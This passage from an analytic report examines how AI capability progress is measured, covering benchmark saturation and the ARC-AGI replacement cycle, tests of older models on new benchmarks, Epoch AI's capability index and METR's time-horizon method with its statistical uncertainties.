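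The six models also cover only three generations, each with a smaller Flash model and a larger Pro one. Each task in the table has 39 to 49 questions, so margins of error are often 10 points or more either way, and the apparent drop in pattern completion from 84% to 80% is not evidence of a real decline.

These results show why a strong general factor can hide uneven growth. Across the six models, scores on algebra word problems and on the picture task of finding what is missing have a rank correlation of 0.90, above the median in Epoch AI's comparison. Yet errors on the algebra fell from 21 to 1, while errors on the picture task fell by little more than half. Correlation measures whether two scores rise together, and the rescaling in principal component analysis removes any difference in how fast they rise, so an ability could improve at a tenth of the usual speed and still fit the general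 factor almost perfectly.

Developers' priorities also affect the pattern of scores. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which barely stood out from chance, gives positive weights to agent tasks such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to understanding video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

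Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for separate efforts. The evidence is slight because Claude models also improved at mathematics over the same period. The component measures their strengths relative to other models of similar general ability, so it can't show how much of their improvement in mathematics came from work on coding.

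### Whether training one skill improves another

Even a perfect correlation between two benchmarks across models would not show that progress on one causes progress on the other. Suppose two teams at a company work on maths and coding, and neither team's work helps the other. Each score rises by 10 points per generation, and individual models vary randomly around these trends with a standard deviation of 5 points. Over five generations, the upward trend contributes a variance of 200 to each score and the random variation contributes 25. The expected correlation is about 200/(200 + 25), or 0.89, even though maths scores would rise just as fast if the company closed its coding team.

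Among models from the same generation, the correlation in this example would be zero. Comparing models released at about the same time is therefore a better check than comparing models released over many years. It still isn't enough, because one company may have more computing power and money than another to spend on every kind of work.

Scores can also rise together because different tests require some of the same abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, examines benchmarks question by question to see which abilities they draw on. One question in BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model has to avoid assumptions about age, but also keep track of who did what and reason from the evidence. A model that gets better at following a story will score higher on this test, even if it relies on stereotypes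 about old people as much as before.

Only training experiments can show directly whether improving one skill improves another, and the results so far are mixed. In the experiments covered earlier, training on coding tasks also raised scores on other benchmarks, but when Qu and colleagues trained a model on factual knowledge, its GPQA-Diamond score fell. The effect seems to depend heavily on what the training consists of.

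The shared rise in scores is still good evidence that models are becoming more capable across a wide range of tasks. If models had improved only on the benchmarks that developers target, they would not have made progress on secret puzzles. Differences in preparation also can't explain why rankings agreed more when models were given equal training. But the shared rise is much weaker evidence that selecting models on one benchmark improves them at other tasks, because computing power, data and separate work on many skills could produce the same pattern.

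How long scores can keep rising together depends on the cause. If a general ability drives the rise, progress should reach fields that nobody has paid to improve. If companies are mostly buying progress one field at a time, Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue only while investment does. Fields that bring in little money would then probably fall behind first.

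## What happens when a saturated benchmark is replaced

Once models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, researchers build a harder one, and the same models often do badly on it. The low scores may only reflect how the designers chose the new tasks, and don't necessarily mean that the earlier progress was narrow.

### The replacement cycle

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) traced this cycle through 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official reports on their models. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to report it less often or drop it. On 27 of the benchmarks, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Of the other 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, 8 dated from 2024, and 2 were older tests of video understanding.

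Dropping a saturated benchmark is reasonable, but published scores on it then stop at about the time scores on its replacement begin, so few models have scores on both. This makes the two records hard to join, even with statistical methods designed for the purpose.

A score of 80% is a crude sign that a benchmark is saturated, because the benchmark can still distinguish a model that scores 82% from one that scores 95%. Akhtar and colleagues point out that matching human performance is not a reliable sign either, since models can still differ above that level.

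On an index of how closely the top scores bunch together, 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. The rates also depend on the settings of the index. When it compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking by saturation hardly changed.

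Saturation can be a good sign, because if a benchmark tests a skill well, scores near the top mean that models have learned the skill.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is the clearest example of the cycle because the same people have replaced it twice. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced it in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs it. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule, such as objects falling to the bottom, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task is meant to be unique and to need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

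The first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark lasted about five years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, while developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 88% using a great deal of computing power.

By then the first version had known weaknesses. Between them, teams in the 2020 competition had solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by using computers to search through huge numbers of possible programs. The organisers also used the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions and reported about 10,000 scores on them. With 100 times as many scores as tasks, the worst-case guarantees for a reused test provide no useful assurance.

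Version 2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. Other tasks require many steps, or have rules that change with the context. The designers kept only tasks that at least two ordinary people had solved.

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games and 110 private games that are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

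The scoring rewards learning quickly. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

with a cap for models that do much better than people. A model that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first.

These rules push weak scores close to zero. A model would score only 0.5% if it completed the first level of every five-level game, using 3.7 times as many actions as the human baseline, and then got stuck. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, also 0.5%, so models may have made more progress in the games than the scores suggest.

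The table shows leading models' scores on each version. The version 3 scores are from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects.

| Model | Date | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February–March 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
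| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |

The last figure for version 3 comes from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Version 1 is now saturated. Ten models share the top score of 98.5% in ARC Prize's results for June to November 2026.

The test setup has a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored far higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were available to all customers and had not been developed for the benchmark.

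ARC Prize now reports a second score from a setup adapted to each provider's models, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Some of the low scores earlier in the year therefore came from models failing to retain their reasoning between moves. But this can't explain the rise from 0.5% to 70.3%, which took place on the standard setup.

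ARC Prize is already considering what the next version should test, including open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

### What a low start can mean

Models may score low at first on a new benchmark because they had mainly learned to do the old test. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from version 1 to version 2 of the ARC benchmark, whatever the type of method. They concluded that all of these systems share a basic weakness in combining rules. Deveci and Ataman also see the drops on new benchmarks as a sign that gains are often specific to one test, although they accept that the new tests may be harder.

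Some direct evidence supports this reading. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed ARC-AGI-3, believes that developers, intentionally or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions. A developer could have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, its reasoning used ARC's number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. Gemini 3 had clearly seen ARC material, but the test doesn't show how much this helped its score.

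The size of the drop is weaker evidence than Vahdati and colleagues suggest, because it has kept shrinking. In May 2025, o3's score was 18 times as high on version 1 as on version 2. For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was 1.4, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it is 1.03. If the drop reflected a basic weakness in combining rules, then within 18 months either models overcame it or developers trained them for version 2 as well. The ratio can't show which happened.

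The other reading is that designers choose tasks that current models fail. Chollet and colleagues openly state the rule that ARC-AGI tasks should be easy for humans and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this an important characteristic of the tasks.

A simple example shows why such a rule makes low scores inevitable. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 tasks, the best current model solves 800, and the designer publishes only the 200 that it failed. The model scores zero on the new benchmark, however general its ability is. If the next model solves 850 of the original tasks, including all those that the first one solved, it scores 50 out of 200, or 25%. In general,

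score on the new benchmark = (new − old)/(1 − old)

where "old" and "new" are the shares of all 1,000 tasks that the two models solve. Here a gain of 5 points on the full set becomes a gain of 25 points on the published tasks. Choosing tasks by failure therefore produces both a start near zero and a steep climb afterwards, even if ability is rising slowly and steadily.

Luck makes scores on the new benchmark rise even faster. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of the 1,000 tasks will fail about 200 on its first attempt. If the designer keeps only those 200, the model starts with a score of zero, but it will solve about 160 of them on a second attempt. Its score rises to 80% without any change in the model, because the tasks were selected for its bad luck. This is the winner's curse in reverse.

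The ARC designers filtered less strictly than this. According to their published procedures, they screened tasks by testing them on people, and for version 3 they also removed levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries. They used their knowledge of AI earlier, when they decided what kinds of task to write. The effect is similar but weaker, since a version 3 that models could already solve would have been useless to them.

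Both readings predict low starting scores, so a low start isn't evidence for one over the other. A test that is too hard for every model also can't be used to rank them. In May 2025 the five best scores on version 2 ranged from 1.6% to 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treated anything below 5% as noise. If the test had 100 tasks, Akhtar and colleagues' index would be about 0.96, which they label "very high saturation". By their own definition this is stagnation, but the index doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

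The order of the models is more informative once scores have risen. In ARC Prize's results, 19 models have scores on both version 2 and version 3, and the rank correlation between the two sets is 0.89. If models had only memorised ways to solve grid puzzles, their version 2 scores should be much worse at predicting how they do in version 3's unfamiliar games. However, the results mix the two test setups for version 3. All 19 models also came out after version 3 launched, so the companies with the best models could have prepared them for both tests.

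There are also large exceptions. GPT-5.6 outscored Claude Sonnet 5.5 on version 2, by 92.5% to 83.9%, but on version 3 GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. The difference in test setup may account for part of this gap.

The gains on version 3 are also suspiciously large compared with the changes on other tests. From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra, the score on version 3's standard setup rose by 55 points, while the score on a broad index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rose from 47 to 53. GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but 4 points lower on DeepSWE.

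The scoring explains some of this. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so a modest improvement in understanding can raise a score from near zero to near 100%. Outsiders also can't rule out that training on similar games contributed.

Work aimed at a benchmark can greatly raise scores on it. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold that other researchers had built with a few of the public games in mind. The scaffold raised the model's score from zero to 97.1% in one game, but in another the score stayed at zero.

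Competition entries have improved quickly too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.2% on version 2 and 75.6% on version 3 on the public leaderboards. The system used an open model without internet access, and Frieder attributes its scores to many separate design and training choices. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on version 2's private tasks rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Such systems solve puzzles they have never seen, but their scores also reflect the skill of the people who built them for this one contest.

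### Running a new benchmark on old models

A cleaner check is to run a new benchmark on models from several earlier generations. Their developers could not have tuned them to it, because it did not exist yet. If earlier gains were limited to the old benchmarks, older and newer models should score about the same.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) did this with BusinessCaseBench in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. The benchmark has 615 questions from 238 business-school cases, each describing a real or invented company facing a decision. One question asks for a valuation of a luxury car maker, and another asks whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with colleagues. Each case came with a model solution for teachers, which the researchers turned into a checklist. An AI judge then marked which points each answer covered.

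They tested four generations of OpenAI's models, which span about two years:

| Model | Average share of points covered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% |

The share of answers that covered every point rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4. Scores rose by at least 10 points in all twelve disciplines with 15 or more questions. They rose by 29 points on questions with numbers and by 21 points on questions without them. This is good evidence against the view that models improve only on the tests in use when their developers build them.

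The high scores also support the second reading of ARC-AGI's low starts. Patel and colleagues describe no step for removing questions that models could answer, and the best model scored 88% straight away. Scores on a new benchmark can therefore start high if its designers don't look for tasks that models fail.

Still, a new benchmark can contain old material. Teachers had used these cases for years, and if the solutions had leaked into training data, newer models might have been trained on more of them than GPT-4 Turbo was. Publishers sell the cases and solutions under licence, which makes a leak less likely. Patel and colleagues also searched five large public collections of training text for word-for-word copies and found no evidence of contamination. But OpenAI does not publish its training data, and a search for exact copies would miss a student's summary of a case or a paraphrased solution.

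Models may also know facts about the real companies from news reports and financial filings. In finance, the three leading models scored 85.9% on real companies but only 70.9% on invented ones, which suggests that such knowledge helps there. But it doesn't explain the trend, because scores rose by similar amounts from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4: 23.4 points on real companies and 23.0 on invented ones. This comparison doesn't test for leaked solutions, which could help equally with both.

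Some of the gain could also come from newer models writing longer answers, which have more chances to cover the points on the checklist. The AI judge gives credit for each point covered but subtracts nothing for false or irrelevant statements elsewhere in the answer. Three different AI judges put the leading models in the same order, but they could all share a bias towards longer answers. People also checked the marking, but the published statistics cover only ten answers that all three markers had graded.

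Neither leaks nor generous marking seems likely to explain a 23-point rise across so many subjects. The later gains are less certain. The share of complete answers rose by only 1.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, well within the margin of error.

Claude Fable 5, a much larger model that Anthropic promoted mainly for software engineering, also did no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 scored 88.0% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%. Their shares of complete answers were also close, at 50.9% and 49.6%. Fable 5 had plenty of room to do better, since about half of its answers were incomplete. Patel and colleagues tentatively conclude that improving a model for software work does not necessarily improve it for business analysis.

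Researchers can make this kind of comparison only if the old models score well above zero on the new test. ARC-AGI-3 would be of little use for it, because even the best models of March 2026 scored 0.5% or less. The old models must also still be available. Patel and colleagues used OpenAI's models because they could still get reliable access to all four.

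## Putting many generations of models on one scale

No single benchmark can usefully compare all the models over longer periods than the one Patel and colleagues studied. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

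Researchers have two main ways to compare many generations of models on one scale. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by linking many benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a person and reports the length of task that a model can manage.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

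The method behind the ECI predicts every score from three numbers:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise as models improve. It is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

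Ho and colleagues estimate all these numbers together from published scores. In a made-up example with three models, both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | Not tested | 73% | 5 |

With a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 73% is 1 unit above, and one that scores 12% is 2 units below. The middle model's capability is therefore 2, and the hard benchmark's difficulty is 4. The new model's capability is 5, which is 1 unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty.

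The method places the old and new models 5 units apart, even though they never took the same test. Testing both on either benchmark would have revealed less about that difference. The formula predicts that the old model would score about 2% on the hard benchmark and the new one about 99% on the easy one, and scores that close to 0% or 100% hardly change even when capability differs a lot.

But the answer depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 3 and the new model's capability only 3.5. Determining which slope is right requires a second shared model. If the gap between the two shared models looked twice as large on the hard benchmark as on the easy one, the hard benchmark's slope would have to be twice the easy one's.

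Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. Their method finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the existing scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI had filled the gaps with guesses when it looked for a general factor, but this method leaves them empty. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because these do little to link one test to another.

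Researchers have to choose the scale's zero and unit, because scores determine only the relative sizes of the differences between models. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

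On the original scale, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or very roughly 15 points on the public scale. The method uses no release dates, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better or that progress is steady.

Ho and colleagues tested how uncertain each model's estimated capability and each benchmark's estimated difficulty were by moving one estimate at a time away from its best-fit value until the error of the whole fit grew by 5%. The further an estimate could move, the more uncertain it was. Difficulty estimates were most uncertain for the newest and hardest benchmarks because most models scored near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

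These error bars show how precisely the available scores determine a value, but they don't cover faults in the scores themselves. Any inflation from contamination or benchmaxxing carries over into the index. If developers inflate a model's score on one benchmark out of 20, the effect is small, but if they inflate its scores on all of them, the index will rise as though the model had improved.

The choice of benchmarks affects the scale too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information. The collection also leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

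A single capability number still predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of the prediction errors reflect the developers' different strengths. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

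### Rating tasks by human working time

METR's scale starts with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions that the AI will get. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour.
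2. An AI agent tries each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff then check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The curve is

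chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. It is the same kind of curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of task length in place of benchmark difficulty. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. The curve that fits these results has h = 2 hours and β = 1, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, or 30 minutes. The table compares this model with a second model with the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve.

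| Task length | First model (β = 1) | Second model (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The second model has an 80% horizon of one hour, twice the first model's. Someone who needs short tasks done reliably would prefer the second model, but the first is more likely to complete a very long task.

A model with a two-hour horizon has, on average, an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. It usually works several times faster than a person would, and its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

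The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails. Failures on very short tasks can also raise the 50% horizon. In a test of its assumptions, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few flatten it and move the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

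METR fitted about a dozen other curves to the same results. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of tasks mattered more, often leaving a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

### New tasks and shorter doubling times

METR's first suite, published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. On these, the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first suite.

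The new suite gave the same doubling time for the whole period but shorter ones for recent years:

| Models included | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and carried over their old estimates.

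The differences in the other rows come mainly from the tasks. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. This increased the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's from about 26 to about 61, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Most of the new horizons were within the margins of error of the old ones, but they fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper.

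Version 1.1 soon had too few tasks that were hard for new models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once. With so few tasks beyond the model's ability, the suite couldn't measure its horizon precisely. METR now warns that values above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

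A few tasks can also move the estimate for a leading model. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had improved greatly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR regards the high scores as genuine. Contamination of the public tasks is unlikely to explain the long trend, because leaving them out made little difference for most models.

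In November 2026, METR reported results on a new set of harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It estimated that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, which exclude the judgement tasks METR also uses, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at a doubling time of seven months.

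Much of the fall in doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 comes from looking only at recent models instead of averaging over all the years since 2019. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is nearly the same as the first suite's result for models since 2024 and longer than the 89 days from version 1.1, so measured progress did not get faster with each new suite.

### Errors in the human times

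METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact, but it often isn't. People who attempt the same task can take very different amounts of time, and some fail. For tasks without usable results, METR relies on estimates, usually from experts. Of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, only 5 had measured human times.

The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

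The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. Suppose three successive models have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If everyone METR hired took 2.3 times as long as a typical professional, the true horizons would be about 26, 52 and 104 minutes, each still twice the one before.

An error that grows with task length would distort the measured doubling time. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Suppose the horizon really rose from 10 to 640 minutes in two years, which is six doublings, or one every four months. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, METR would have measured 320 minutes instead of 640. It would then count five doublings and report a doubling time of 4.8 months, so progress would look slower than it was.

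Other errors could make progress look faster than it is. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times will therefore tend to be ones whose length METR overestimated, another case of the winner's curse. By one rough estimate, correcting this would shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

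Cutting only the newest model's horizon by 30% would remove about half a doubling. Over a rise of five doublings, that would lengthen the doubling time by around 11%. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts instead lengthens horizons by 28 to 47%. The latest horizons could therefore be too high or too low overall, but none of these corrections comes close to removing the upward trend.

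### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection, which would remain even if METR had timed every task perfectly. It argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. On a thermometer, going from 10°C to 11°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 30°C to 31°C. On an exam, going from 3 correct answers to 4 may take far less improvement than going from 9 to 10. A higher mark still suggests a better student, but we can't tell from the difference in marks how much better.

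Combining tests with a formula doesn't solve this problem, because the size of each step depends on the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is 1 unit under the ECI method, and a rise from 50% to 88% is 2. Those values come from the logistic curve, and the data give little reason to prefer that curve over others. Lewis cites a check by Ho and colleagues in which a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the scores equally well.

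The method also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its slope and position. But designers build new benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. New tests that suit the newest models could make steady progress look faster. Epoch AI found that progress in programming and mathematics has been faster since 2024, and Lewis suspects that such tests contributed to this result.

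Time horizons have real units, but each extra hour need not represent the same gain in capability. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to horizon, that single update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Each doubling of the horizon would then be a roughly equal step in capability.

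The choice between hours and doublings can reverse the apparent trend. Here are four invented models, released a year apart:

| Model | Horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | – | – |
| Second | 4 hours | 3 | 2.0 |
| Third | 12 hours | 8 | 1.6 |
| Fourth | 30 hours | 18 | 1.3 |

The same results show progress accelerating if we count hours and slowing down if we count doublings. Both descriptions are correct. More data would not settle which scale measures capability, because both use the same horizons and differ only in which increases count as equal.

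Any rescaling that keeps larger numbers larger leaves the models in the same order, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on the scale. The rate of progress does depend on it, as does any claim that progress in capability is speeding up or slowing down. The order is less certain for models that score close together or have different strengths. For example, adding new coding benchmarks could move a model that is good at coding above one that is better at working with images.

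A related difficulty is that extrapolation requires choosing a curve to extend. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the version 1.1 results. The curves fit the existing data about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

The best reply to Lewis is that METR's formula gives a reason to count doublings. In the formula, a model's odds of success on a task are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's horizon and t is the task's length. If β is the same for every model, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds on every task by the same amount, whatever the starting horizon. When β is 1, the odds double, so a 20% chance (1 to 4) becomes 33% (1 to 2), and a 50% chance (1 to 1) becomes 67% (2 to 1).

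This condition seems to hold fairly well. METR compared curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the version with one shared β did best. Lewis accepts that such a scale can have equal steps in the odds of passing test tasks, but still argues that passing them is not the same as capability, just as the odds of answering exam questions correctly are not the same as skill at mathematics.

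Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to check how task length relates to difficulty for AI. They let difficulty rise with length in whatever pattern fitted best. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Lewis is also right about the time scale here, since equal ratios of time were not equal steps in difficulty.

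Yet the same study gives the strongest support for METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its passes and failures, without converting it into minutes. After they adjusted the zero and the unit, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). So although the conversion into minutes is distorted for models with horizons of a few minutes, the nearly straight line on METR's chart also appears when ability is measured by the odds of success.

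The ECI shows a similar trend across a much wider set of tests. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85. By their formula, a typical year's rise of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so it doubles roughly every four months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use logistic curves and both sets of tests were designed with the models of their time in mind. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that the upward trend comes from a peculiarity of METR's tasks.

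Lewis's objection therefore defeats claims that one model is ten times as capable as another, or that capability in general is growing exponentially. It is much weaker against narrower claims about the odds of success on a stated kind of task. A manager deciding whether to give an AI model a two-day software job can use the model's horizon in hours without knowing what counts as an equal step in capability.

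## Telling a steady trend from a plateau, a break or an artefact

A chart of the frontier shows only the best score so far, so it can never go down. By default, Epoch AI and METR fit their trends to the models that set those records, so part of the rise could come from the method. The scores are also few and noisy, so a plateau or a change of pace can easily appear by chance.

### Records without progress

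Suppose models never improve, and each new model's score is a random draw from the same normal distribution. The record still climbs as more models come out:

| Number of models | Expected record, in standard deviations above average | Expected number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

A chart of these records would rise by one standard deviation between the 10th model and the 100th. But records would become rare, because the nth model has a 1/n chance of beating all n − 1 before it.

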